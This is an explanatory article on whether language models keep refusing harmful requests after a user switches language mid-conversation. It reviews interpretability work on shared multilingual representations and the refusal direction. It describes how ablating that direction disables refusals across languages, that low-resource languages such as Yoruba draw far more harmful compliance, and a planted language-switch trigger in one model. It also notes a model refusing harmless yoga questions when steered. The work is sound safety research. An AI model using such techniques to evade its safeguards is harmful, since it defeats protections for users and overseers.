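# How language models' safety behaviour holds up when a conversation changes language

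## What a language switch is and what has to survive it

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, including requests for help in hurting somebody. Whether a model should refuse a request often depends on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation. Many users change language partway through a conversation. When they do, an earlier message that called for caution should still make the model cautious when it answers a message in the new language.

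Suppose a user writes in English that his neighbour's dog barks all night and that he is going to poison it. The model refuses to help. He then asks in Swahili, *Ni vyakula gani vya nyumbani ambavyo ni hatari kwa mbwa?* ("Which household foods are dangerous for dogs?"). Dog owners often ask this and vets' websites answer it, so only the English message gives the model a reason to hold back. If the model would hold back when asked the same question in English but supplies the list when asked in Swahili, the language switch has weakened its caution.

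A turn is one message from the user or the model, and a language switch is a change of language between one turn and the next. The safety state is whatever earlier turns established that should make the model more careful now. Here it consists of the stated aim and the refusal already given; elsewhere it might be a rule the chatbot's operator set at the start. Persistence is the safety state's continued effect on later answers.

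### What the model has to work with

A language model receives the whole conversation again at each turn, because it keeps no record of the user itself. *SwiftCache* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, describes a conversation as a series of independent requests. For each one, software joins everything written so far to the new message and submits the whole as one text. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the Claude models, likewise tells them to send the full history with each request. (A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the history for a few minutes, which changes who stores the text.) So when the model answers the Swahili question, the text it receives includes the English sentence about poisoning the dog, word for word.

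There are exceptions. OpenAI has added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT. A separate model writes these short notes on earlier warning signs because a request in a later conversation can look benign without them. The notes are part of the product rather than the language model itself. Some methods for saving memory, by contrast, discard part of the model's stored work on earlier text. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that one such method, H2O, permanently discards tokens that later turns may need. A deployed chatbot could therefore lose a warning for reasons unrelated to language.

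How the model uses the earlier text depends on its architecture, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer reads a token's vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examines Gaperon-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed the residual-stream account in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using toy models with at most two layers. According to them, information that one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it.

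Most of a layer's machinery handles one token at a time. Attention is the part that moves information between tokens, so whatever the Swahili question gets from the English threat has to come through attention. Each token produces a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. The model compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens before it, turns the matches into weights, and passes on the weighted sum of the values:

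r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here A_ij is the weight that token i gives to an earlier token j, and v_j is token j's value. Elhage and colleagues stress that which tokens attention draws on is separable from what information it moves. A Swahili question can therefore miss an English warning either because its queries match the English keys poorly or because they match well but the values they retrieve are of little use.

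Attention runs only backwards, from later tokens to earlier ones, so serving systems can store the keys and values of old tokens and compute only the new ones, as Hu and colleagues explain. The stored keys and values of the English threat are the same whether the follow-up is in English or Swahili, because nothing that comes later can alter them. If a researcher changes only the language of the last message and the model becomes less cautious, the fault lies in how later tokens use the stored keys and values, or in a poor fit between those tokens and what was stored, rather than in how the model processed the threat.

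### Five steps from a warning to a refusal

For the English threat to affect the Swahili answer, the model must complete five steps. First, it must encode the earlier turn so that the vectors at those tokens represent the user's intent to kill an animal. Second, it must retrieve that information when it processes the later turn. Third, it must consider the two turns together, because a question about dangerous foods is worrying only in light of the threat. It must then decide to refuse and, finally, write the refusal in any language.

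The five steps are an analyst's way of dividing up the work, and a transformer, which runs every layer on every token, need not keep them in separate places. There is some evidence, though, that weighing the harm and deciding to refuse are separate inside the model. Researchers often find that a property corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, meaning a pattern of numbers that is stronger when the property is present. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark and study of multilingual safety, describes two such directions in its review of earlier work. A harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests, and removing a distinct refusal direction makes a model stop refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the two nearly perpendicular at every layer of Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major Indic languages. A model might therefore represent the danger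 to the dog and still provide the list.

A model that refuses a request also has to choose a language for the refusal, and models often choose the wrong one when a prompt mixes languages. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) gave five models prompts that combined English and Korean, and checked whether they replied in the language that native speakers expected. On the simpler prompts, between 60.9% and 85.8% of replies did. When the prompt named the language, nearly all of them did, so the models could write both languages well enough but were failing to work out which one the user wanted. Their choice followed surface features of the prompt, namely how much of it was in each script and which language its last word was in.

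After a language switch, a model can answer in the language of the latest message (query-following) or stay in the language of the earlier conversation (context-anchoring). If it refuses in English after the user has moved to Swahili, the user may not be able to read the refusal, and an automatic scorer that looks for Swahili refusal phrases may misclassify it.

### Seeing inside the model

The final answer alone cannot show which step failed. A list of foods dangerous to dogs looks the same whether the model never retrieved the threat or retrieved it and answered anyway. Researchers have three main tools for examining the steps before the answer.

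A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activations, such as whether the text at this point is French or English. Ablation means removing something from the model's computation to see what changes. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) ablates by subtraction, replacing a vector h with h − Ph, where Ph is the part of h that lies along the directions a probe has identified. Ablation is useful after probing because a model does not necessarily use everything a probe can decode.

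Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues describe it as three passes. A clean run has the ingredient of interest, a corrupt run has that ingredient spoiled, and a patched run repeats the corrupt one with a single component's activation copied over from the clean one. The measure is how much of the original effect returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) × 100%

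In the dog example, the clean run would contain the threat, and the corrupt run would have a remark about the weather in its place. If copying the activations at one layer from the clean run into the corrupt run brings the refusal back, that layer carries information about the threat.

The same study shows why a probe is not enough by itself. During training, Gaperon-8B's developers had planted a trigger, three Latin words that make the model continue in French. Through most of the middle and later layers, probes classified the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last token position at any layer stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present. The authors suggest that it lies at right angles to the usual French–English direction, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in those layers, and they base their conclusion on the interventions. A planted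 trigger is an unusual signal, and a user's threat may well behave differently. Still, failing to detect the threat with a probe after the Swahili message would be weak evidence that it had gone.

### Mixing languages and switching between them

People mix languages within a sentence, within a message or between turns. One prompt used by Oh and colleagues mixes them within a sentence, asking an English question about exercise that contains the Korean words for "warm-up set". People mix languages within a message when, for instance, they paste an English draft and add an instruction in Korean. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, built harmful test prompts on this pattern, putting two components of each prompt independently into English, Chinese or Spanish. When people switch between turns, they write each message in a single language but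 change language from one message to the next.

Linguists call all of these code-switching. Here the term means only mixing languages within one message, and a change between turns is called a language switch. The two pose different problems for safety. A code-switched message contains unusual text, and everything suspicious about it is in that one message. After a language switch, each message is ordinary text in its own language and the danger comes only from the combination, so a filter that checked the Swahili question on its own would be right to pass it.

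This kind of switching is normal. Most people are multilingual and most multilinguals code-switch, according to *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), and *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million real ChatGPT conversations, lists switching languages among users' common habits. The most detailed observation comes from Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and the local Creole (Papiamentu on Curaçao, Papiamento on Aruba) in daily life. Between April and June 2026, for *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), Bush, Minnaar and colleagues asked 42 university students there to hold two five-minute conversations with a chatbot, one about university life and one about local food and culture. The chatbot opened in English, did not tell students which language to use, and was instructed to reply in the language of the latest message.

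Between 28% and 67% of the students changed language at least once, depending on the topic and on which of two models they used. They mixed languages within a message in only 13 of 479 messages, or 1.6% to 3.2% across the four combinations of model and topic. Between 89% and 97% of the switches came just after the chatbot had asked a new question. As Bush and colleagues point out, that figure means little because they had told the chatbot to end every turn with a question, so almost any switch would follow one.

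Topic probably mattered more. The share of messages in the Creole or Spanish rose from 15% in the university conversation to 24% in the cultural one, though the rise was statistically reliable only among students who talked to GPT-5.5 and was absent among those who talked to Llama 4 Maverick. The sample is small, and 22 of the 64 people who started did not finish. Nobody discussed anything dangerous, so the study provides no evidence about safety. It suggests that a test using only code-switched messages would miss the more common pattern, at least in typed chat. The paper recommends that test conversations change language in both directions, including into a low-resource language.

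Most safety research has not worked this way. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that work on English alone dominated throughout. Chinese, the next most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often. They called for safety tests that use multilingual conversations of several turns.

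### Resource level and the cost of the switch itself

The dog example uses Swahili, a language models have seen far less of than English. A language's resource level is how much text in it was available for training. Researchers usually rate it as high, medium or low, but the cut-offs vary. One scheme that Bush and colleagues describe sorts languages into six classes by counting Wikipedia articles and catalogued datasets, with English and Spanish at the top, Dutch one class below and Papiamentu near the bottom. Another, from a large machine-translation project, treats a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million publicly available sentence pairs aligned with another language. Yong and colleagues count Swahili as under-resourced.

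A language's resource level makes it harder to tell whether a switch caused unsafe behaviour. Safety is usually measured by the harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Models tend to do worse on safety in low-resource languages even when the whole exchange is in one language. Earlier work that *Minionese* reviews found unsafe outputs to be roughly three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. A model that supplies the list in Swahili might therefore have supplied it even if the threat had also been in Swahili.

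Conversation length is also a complication, because models can evidently lose track of earlier turns even without a language switch. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) spread tasks such as coding and mathematics over several turns, without changing language, instead of stating each task all at once. Mean accuracy across eight models fell by 36.3 percentage points, and by a further 4.4 points when the conversation included clarifying talk that didn't change the task. These were not safety tasks, and the best models held up well on coding.

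The switch cost is therefore the quantity that matters. It is the part of a fall in persistence that is due to the change of language, after removing the effect of each language on its own. Measuring it requires, at a minimum, comparing the English-then-Swahili conversation with the same conversation wholly in English and wholly in Swahili. It is a hypothesis that the switch cost is greater than zero, and there is a fair case against it. The English threat is still in the text when the Swahili question arrives, so if a model represents "poison the dog" in much the same way in both languages, it should have little trouble connecting the question to the threat.

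## How models represent one meaning in many languages

A model can connect a threat made in English to a question asked in Swahili only if its representations of the two languages overlap. Interpretability research suggests that they do partway through the model. Researchers usually describe three stages, in which early layers process the words of a particular language, middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages largely share, and late layers turn that meaning back into words of one language.

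The Swahili question about the dog contains *hatari*, the word for "dangerous". The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may cut *hatari* into fragments that mean nothing separately, and the early layers then have to put the word back together. By the middle layers, the vector at the end of the word should resemble the one for English "dangerous". If the model replies in Swahili, its late layers must then produce Swahili words for the answer.

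Some languages need more processing in a model's early layers than others. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They built the tokenizer from equal amounts of text in each language, but it still often broke Arabic words into small pieces. The first few of the model's 12 layers then mostly reassembled these words, which left fewer layers to process their meaning.

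### Reading the middle layers as words

The best-known early evidence for the three stages comes from Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied Llama-2, a family of open models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A transformer normally produces word probabilities only after its last layer. It multiplies the final vector h by a matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities:

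P(next token) = softmax(Uh)

Vectors have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step to a vector from a middle layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

In one task, Wendler and colleagues showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word *fleur* ("flower") without its translation. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could read each word's probability directly. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor "flower" had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the English word led from layer 41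 to layer 70 and the Chinese word from layer 71. Fill-in-the-blank sentences gave much the same pattern.

These were toy tasks with one-word answers. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison using ordinary text. They gave four models 5,260 English sentences and professional Chinese translations, took the vector at the last token of each sentence, and used the angle between the two vectors in each pair to measure their similarity. Vectors inside a model tend to be similar whatever the text, so the researchers subtracted the average similarity of sentences that did not match. Translations were closer to each other than unrelated sentences were, most clearly in the middle layers. However, this result only shows relative closeness, and two close vectors can still differ in a way that affects a later layer's output.

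### Swapping the meaning and keeping the language

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to test whether the model uses what similar vectors have in common. One prompt asked Llama-2 to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time.

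The researchers copied activations from a prompt translating "book" into Italian into a prompt translating "lemon" into Chinese. When they did this at any layer up to 11, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. Copying between layers 12 and 16 made it write "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers made it write "book" in Italian. The model had evidently determined the output language before it processed the concept to be translated, so the researchers could change the language without changing the meaning.

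This left two explanations open. The model might hold "book" as a meaning independent of language, or it might hold a specifically German "book" and have a separate route from German to each other language. To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one word across several languages. Suppose that a word's vector is the sum of a part for its meaning, z_C, and a part for its language, z_ℓ. The average over k languages is then

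(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓi) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓi

Averaging a model's vectors for the same word in several languages preserves the word's meaning and blurs only the language. If meaning and language were inseparable, averaging should blur both. Researchers averaged the vectors for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, then substituted the result for the vector for the French "lemon". The model wrote "book" in Chinese, with a higher probability than when they used the vector from one language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages. The researchers saw the same improvement in five other models.

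This is good but limited evidence that models use shared meanings. Dumas and colleagues point out that they tested only very simple concepts and none specific to one language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods. A concept like "lemon" is much simpler than an intention to poison a neighbour's dog.

### Tracing one question in three languages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They replaced hard-to-read parts of the network with a substitute built from features, each of which responds to something a person can usually recognise, such as a mention of size. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

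The three maps had a common core. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in every language and led to features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the text and steered the model to "large" or to its French or Chinese equivalent. To check this, the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. They could also replace "small" with "hot", or change only the language.

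The languages shared only some of the features. Of 27 features in the parts of the map that the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 influenced the answer enough to appear in all three maps. The synonym swap also required activating the features at about six times their normal level. In a broader comparison of paragraphs with their translations, the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also larger in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

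The method does not show why the model attends to particular parts of the text. This is its most important limitation for studying a language switch, because the threat can reach the later question only through attention. In this example, the map is missing an important link between the request for an opposite and the answer "large", because that link worked by changing where the model attended.

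### Grammar, and why sharing is partial

Grammar is a harder test than meaning of whether models share representations across languages, because grammatical rules differ between languages. Spanish changes the verb for every person, English adds an *-s* for "he" or "she", and Swedish does neither. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how six models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages.

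They gave each model prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he" and had it supply the verb's ending. In the corrupted run they changed the pronoun, for instance from "he" to "I". Each attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel with their own queries, keys and values. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted one, and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right ending over the wrong one. They charted how much each head mattered in each language, then correlated these charts between languages within the same model.

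Among languages that mark person and number on the verb, the average correlation was 0.59, where 1 would mean that the same heads mattered in the same proportions. Correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.32. A looser measure, which also worked for languages without such endings, showed much less similarity between Spanish-like languages and Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish. English moved between the groups, and was closer to the conjugating languages when the sentence called for "speaks" than when it called for "speak". The similarity between two languages therefore depended on whether they needed the same operation at that point. *The Same but Different*, an earlier case study of English and Chinese, also found evidence of shared circuits.

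Gidi and colleagues report that attention heads important in two languages divided their attention in nearly the same way in both, with a similarity of about 0.93. This figure is less impressive than it looks because it covers only heads already among the top 20 in both languages and sorts everything they attended to into the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention patterns show where information may come from but not always what it is or whether the model needs it. The study also used artificial prompts, kept only cases the model got right, and left out the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

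Refusing a request is a different task from conjugating a verb, so there is no reason to expect the figure of 0.59 to apply to it. The study is still a reason to doubt that a mechanism found in English will work the same way in other languages. Gidi and colleagues similarly expect alignment methods to transfer between languages when the underlying computation is shared, and perhaps not otherwise.

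### How the late layers choose a language

Models sometimes answer in the wrong language, and these failures show what the late layers do. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) studied Llama3-8B, which often switches to English when a user writes in another language. On average across 15 languages, only 36.5% of its responses were entirely in the right language.

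The researchers used a refined version of the logit lens to examine the model just before the first word in the wrong language. In the middle layers, English words ranked highest in both successful and failed replies. In the last few layers, words in the user's language overtook them in successful replies, while English stayed ahead in failed ones. When the researchers replaced only the first wrong token with the one a multilingually trained version of the model would have written, the share of responses in the right language rose sharply to 68.9%.

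*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes a similar failure, focusing on the language the model switches into. The team trained sparse autoencoders on the Qwen models. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's vectors from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Some of these features respond to one language. In replies that unexpectedly switched to Chinese, the Chinese feature's activation rose over the preceding tokens and peaked at the first Chinese token. The team found this in all five models they checked.

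To test whether the Chinese feature helped to cause the slip into Chinese, the researchers removed varying amounts of it from the final layer's vector at the token just before the change. The more they removed, the less often the model slipped, while removing the feature for an unrelated language made almost no difference. They then trained models with a penalty that applied when the unwanted language's feature became too active. Slips into Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22% of responses in a small Qwen model, but only from 0.96% to 0.66% in a larger one.

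These are changes of language that the model makes by mistake in the middle of a reply, unlike a user's deliberate switch between turns. The experiments are still relevant because they locate part of the choice of language late in the model, after the stage at which it would detect a threat. A model that refuses in the wrong language may therefore still have detected the threat correctly.

### Does the shared space lean towards English?

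Wendler and colleagues suggested that Llama-2 works with concepts, and that these lie closer to English words than to those of other languages because the model was trained on so much more English. This would explain why "flower" appears between *fleur* and its Chinese translation. They rejected the explanation that the model translates everything into English, processes it in English, and translates it back. The logit lens detects only the part of a vector that bears on the next word, and in the middle layers most of the vector pointed in other directions.

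Results from other models support the idea that the lean towards English comes from the training data. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, were closer to Chinese words than to English ones when it processed English text. BLOOM, whose training data had a more even mixture of languages, did not clearly lean towards any language, yet translations were still close together in its middle layers. This suggests that a model can represent the same meaning similarly across languages without relying on one dominant language.

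Harrasse and colleagues took English away altogether. For each feature in their models they calculated how evenly it was active across languages:

H = −Σ p_l log p_l

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. A feature that responds to one language scores zero, and one that responds equally to all of them gets the highest score. In their 12-layer models, scores were low at the start, rose in the middle and fell towards the end, whether English made up 90% of the training text or 20%. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same rise and fall.

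They conclude that the shared space is a property of the architecture. That may be too strong, because the result comes from a single English-free model with fewer than 200 million parameters, and their four-layer models did not show the pattern at all. The result does show that English is not necessary for a shared space. But as English's share of the training text grew, the overlap between its features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%.

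Claude 3.5 Haiku also leaned towards English at the output. Its shared features for largeness often had stronger direct links to the English word than to words in other languages, which relied more on additional language-specific features. Anthropic's researchers described English as the default. Harrasse and colleagues found a compatible pattern in their own models, where the dominant language needed fewer of the features that are active on most of a language's tokens.

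The two sides of the dispute are partly measuring different things. One side measures which words a middle-layer vector is nearest to, and in models trained mostly on English these are usually English words. The other tests whether a model needs English to connect two other languages, and it seems not to. The bias towards English would matter for safety if it made switching languages riskier in one direction than in the other. For example, a model that represents threats more clearly in English than in Swahili might retain information about an English threat when the user switches to Swahili, but lose information about a Swahili threat when the user switches to English. None of these experiments tested for this difference.

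### From shared meanings to shared caution

The patching experiments with "book" and "lemon" come closest to the situation after a language switch. Dumas and colleagues put vectors from a German prompt into the middle of a French-to-Chinese one, and the model could still use them when processing later tokens. This worked up to about layer 15, after which the last token no longer took information from that word. So attention can pick up a meaning that the model formed while processing another language, at least when the meaning is a common noun and the prompt asks for it directly. This favours the view that a language switch does little harm.

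A threat is harder to retrieve, partly because the Swahili question doesn't refer to it. The layer at which Swahili words reach the shared form may also matter, because attention at each layer uses only the vectors at that layer. If Swahili words reach the shared form in later layers than English words do, as Arabic words seem to in the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained, a Swahili question would have fewer layers in which to match the English threat. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it by comparing, layer by layer, how strongly the question's tokens attend to the threat in each language.

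A shared feature can also be weaker in one language than in another. When Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Arabic, Chinese or German, the largest changes were in the late layers, where features for that language became stronger. The researchers attribute the original weakness mainly to faint signals and poor tokenization, and less to missing circuits.

*Qwen-Scope* provides the evidence most closely related to safety. Its researchers found features that respond to toxic English text and used them, unchanged, to detect toxic text in other languages. In English, the best detectors scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure that combines the share of toxic texts a detector catches with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. They also worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Detection worked better with the larger of two models. The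 toxicity features found for each language overlapped most in the middle layers and among European languages. If features for a user's harmful intent behave similarly, they would work less well on a Swahili question than on a French one. But the test measured how well researchers could use a model's features to detect toxic text, and the model might not rely on those features when it responds.

A model can have the knowledge a question requires and still answer wrongly. *Bridging the Language Gap*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, starts from the observation that models can answer a question in English that requires chaining several facts, but get the same question wrong in another language. Connecting the threat to the Swahili question also requires chaining, so the same weakness could affect it.

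Finally, the model has to act on what it has recognised. The Qwen Team cites work suggesting that a model already represents what harmful content is before safety training, and that the training links this representation to refusal. If most of the training examples were in English, the link could be weaker when the model reaches the same concept from Swahili.

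## The refusal direction and how far it carries across languages

Researchers can examine the link between recognising harm and refusing by removing or adding the refusal direction. In the open chat models they have tested, a direction found with English prompts also controls refusal in many other languages. So a threat in English probably has to act through this direction to make a model refuse a question in Swahili.

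### Finding the direction and testing it

The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and gave each 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in English. They recorded the model's vectors at the tokens just after the instruction, which are fixed markers that chat software inserts before the reply. By then the model has read the whole request but has not started to answer.

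For each layer l and each of these positions i, the researchers subtracted the average vector for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones:

r_i,l = mean of x_i,l over harmful prompts − mean of x_i,l over harmless prompts

Here x_i,l is the model's vector at that position and layer. Whatever the two sets of prompts share cancels out, leaving their average difference. Every layer and position yields a candidate direction, so the researchers tested them all on further prompts. They kept the one that best turned refusal off when removed and on when added, while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

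To remove the chosen direction, they scaled it to length 1, written r̂, and applied

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number that measures how far x extends along the direction. The subtraction sets it to zero and leaves the rest of the vector alone. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, so that no layer could write the direction back in. Adding it was simpler and needed only one layer:

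x′ = x + r

Later researchers often multiply r by a number α to control the strength.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced those refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Unlike a probe, these interventions show that the direction affects whether the model refuses.

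The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger", and other researchers use the same subtraction to find what they call a harmfulness direction.

The claim that refusal has a single direction also needs qualifying. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, including requests too vague to answer and requests beyond a model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. Adding any of the directions increased refusals in much the same way, but removing the safety direction left roughly 30% to 50% of refusals in place for the vague or impossible requests. A single direction is therefore a fair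 approximation for refusals on safety grounds, the kind that matters in the dog example.

### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the direction works outside English. They used Google Translate to put Arditi and colleagues' prompts into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. Their dataset, PolyRefuse, has 572 harmful test prompts in each of its 14 languages, including English. To measure compliance, the researchers translated the models' replies into English and used WildGuard, an open classifier, to classify each one as a refusal or not.

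Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English, 3.5% in German and 82.9% in Yoruba. Yoruba was also by far the worst language for Qwen2.5-7B (74.0%) and Gemma-2-9B (56.6%). Resource level does not explain all the differences, since Llama complied with 25.0% of the prompts in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, both of which have plenty of text online.

When the researchers removed the English direction, compliance rose substantially in all the languages they call safety-aligned, meaning those where the models had refused reliably. It also rose in Yoruba, from 57% to 87% in Gemma. In English, Llama's refusal rate fell from 99% to 2%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 68.5 to 68.0. As controls, the researchers removed two other difference vectors, taken from different layers or positions. One left the refusal rate at 100%. The other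 cut it to 55% but damaged the model's general abilities more. The large effect therefore came from that particular direction, not from disturbing the model in general.

Directions taken from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance to nearly 90% or higher across the safety-aligned languages in all three models. In Gemma, it also raised compliance in Yoruba from about 58% to over 90%. Directions from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. Those from Yoruba mostly did not, although they transferred somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refused most often in Yoruba.

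The directions transfer because they are nearly parallel. Wang and colleagues found high cosine similarities between the directions for different languages, highest near the layer where they had extracted the direction, around layer 12 in Llama. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a similar result for Sarvam-30B, a larger model with a different design that sends each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks. At layer 11, its harmfulness directions for English and five Indic languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90, and the similarity among the Indic languages alone was about 0.95.

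A little geometry shows why two directions need not match exactly. Suppose refusal in German depends on one direction, and a researcher removes another whose cosine similarity with it is c. A vector that points along the German direction then keeps this share of its original length in that direction:

share left = 1 − c²

If c is 0.9, only 19% is left. If c is 0, the removal has no effect on refusal in German.

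The way Wang and colleagues chose their prompts limits what the parallel directions show. For each language they listed the words that typically open a refusal, such as *Ich* ("I") in German, and calculated a refusal score:

score = log P(next token opens a refusal) − log P(next token does not)

The researchers dropped harmful prompts with negative scores before extracting the direction, so the Yoruba direction comes from the minority of harmful prompts that the model was inclined to refuse. Parallel directions show that when models refuse, they do so in much the same way across languages, but provide little information about the prompts that the models answered. Llama's refusals of Yoruba prompts typically began with "I", which suggests that it often refused in English.

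### Does poor separation explain the gap?

If languages share a refusal direction, it is puzzling that Llama complies so much more often in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group, harmful or harmless, and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is then

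s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The silhouette score, averaged over all prompts, is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. The table lists Wang and colleagues' scores alongside their compliance rates before any intervention.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation | Llama-3.1-8B: compliance | Qwen2.5-7B: separation | Qwen2.5-7B: compliance | Gemma-2-9B: separation | Gemma-2-9B: compliance |
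|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% | 0.39 | 9.6% | 0.31 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% | 0.24 | 13.5% | 0.29 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% | 0.20 | 14.9% | 0.28 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% | 0.21 | 21.0% | 0.28 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% | 0.29 | 74.0% | 0.23 | 56.6% |

The explanation fits Gemma, where compliance rises as separation falls, but not the other two models. In both, Yoruba has the highest separation of the four non-English languages but also by far the highest compliance. In Llama, German has less than half the separation of English but is almost as safe.

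Wang and colleagues attribute the odd score for Yoruba to harmful prompts that lie close together but are not well separated from the harmless ones. That is possible, because a compact group has a small *a*, which raises the score. But if the score can be fairly high when separation is poor, it is weak evidence about separation in any language. The score also counts distance in every direction, whereas refusal depends mainly on how far a prompt extends along one of them. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured distance along that direction instead. They found that models often still distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in languages where they fail to refuse, so poor separation explains at most part of those failures.

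Another experiment by Wang and colleagues better supports the idea that a prompt's position matters. They calculated the average difference between the vectors of harmful prompts that a model had answered and those it had refused. Subtracting this difference from the vectors of the answered prompts reduced compliance from 100% to 25% or less in each of six languages. Some of these figures rest on very few prompts, since Gemma had answered only about eight of the 572 in German. The experiment also compares only harmful prompts, so it does not show that harmful and harmless prompts are hard to tell apart.

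The Yoruba figures need careful interpretation. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba prompts but also 39.8% of harmless ones, so many of its apparent refusals may have had little to do with harm. Their figure implies that the model complied with 56.5% of the harmful prompts, well below the 74.0% that Wang and colleagues reported for the same model, though Aziz and colleagues used an extended version of PolyRefuse and a different judge. Scoring could easily explain small differences between languages, but the gap between German and Yoruba is too large for that.

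### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

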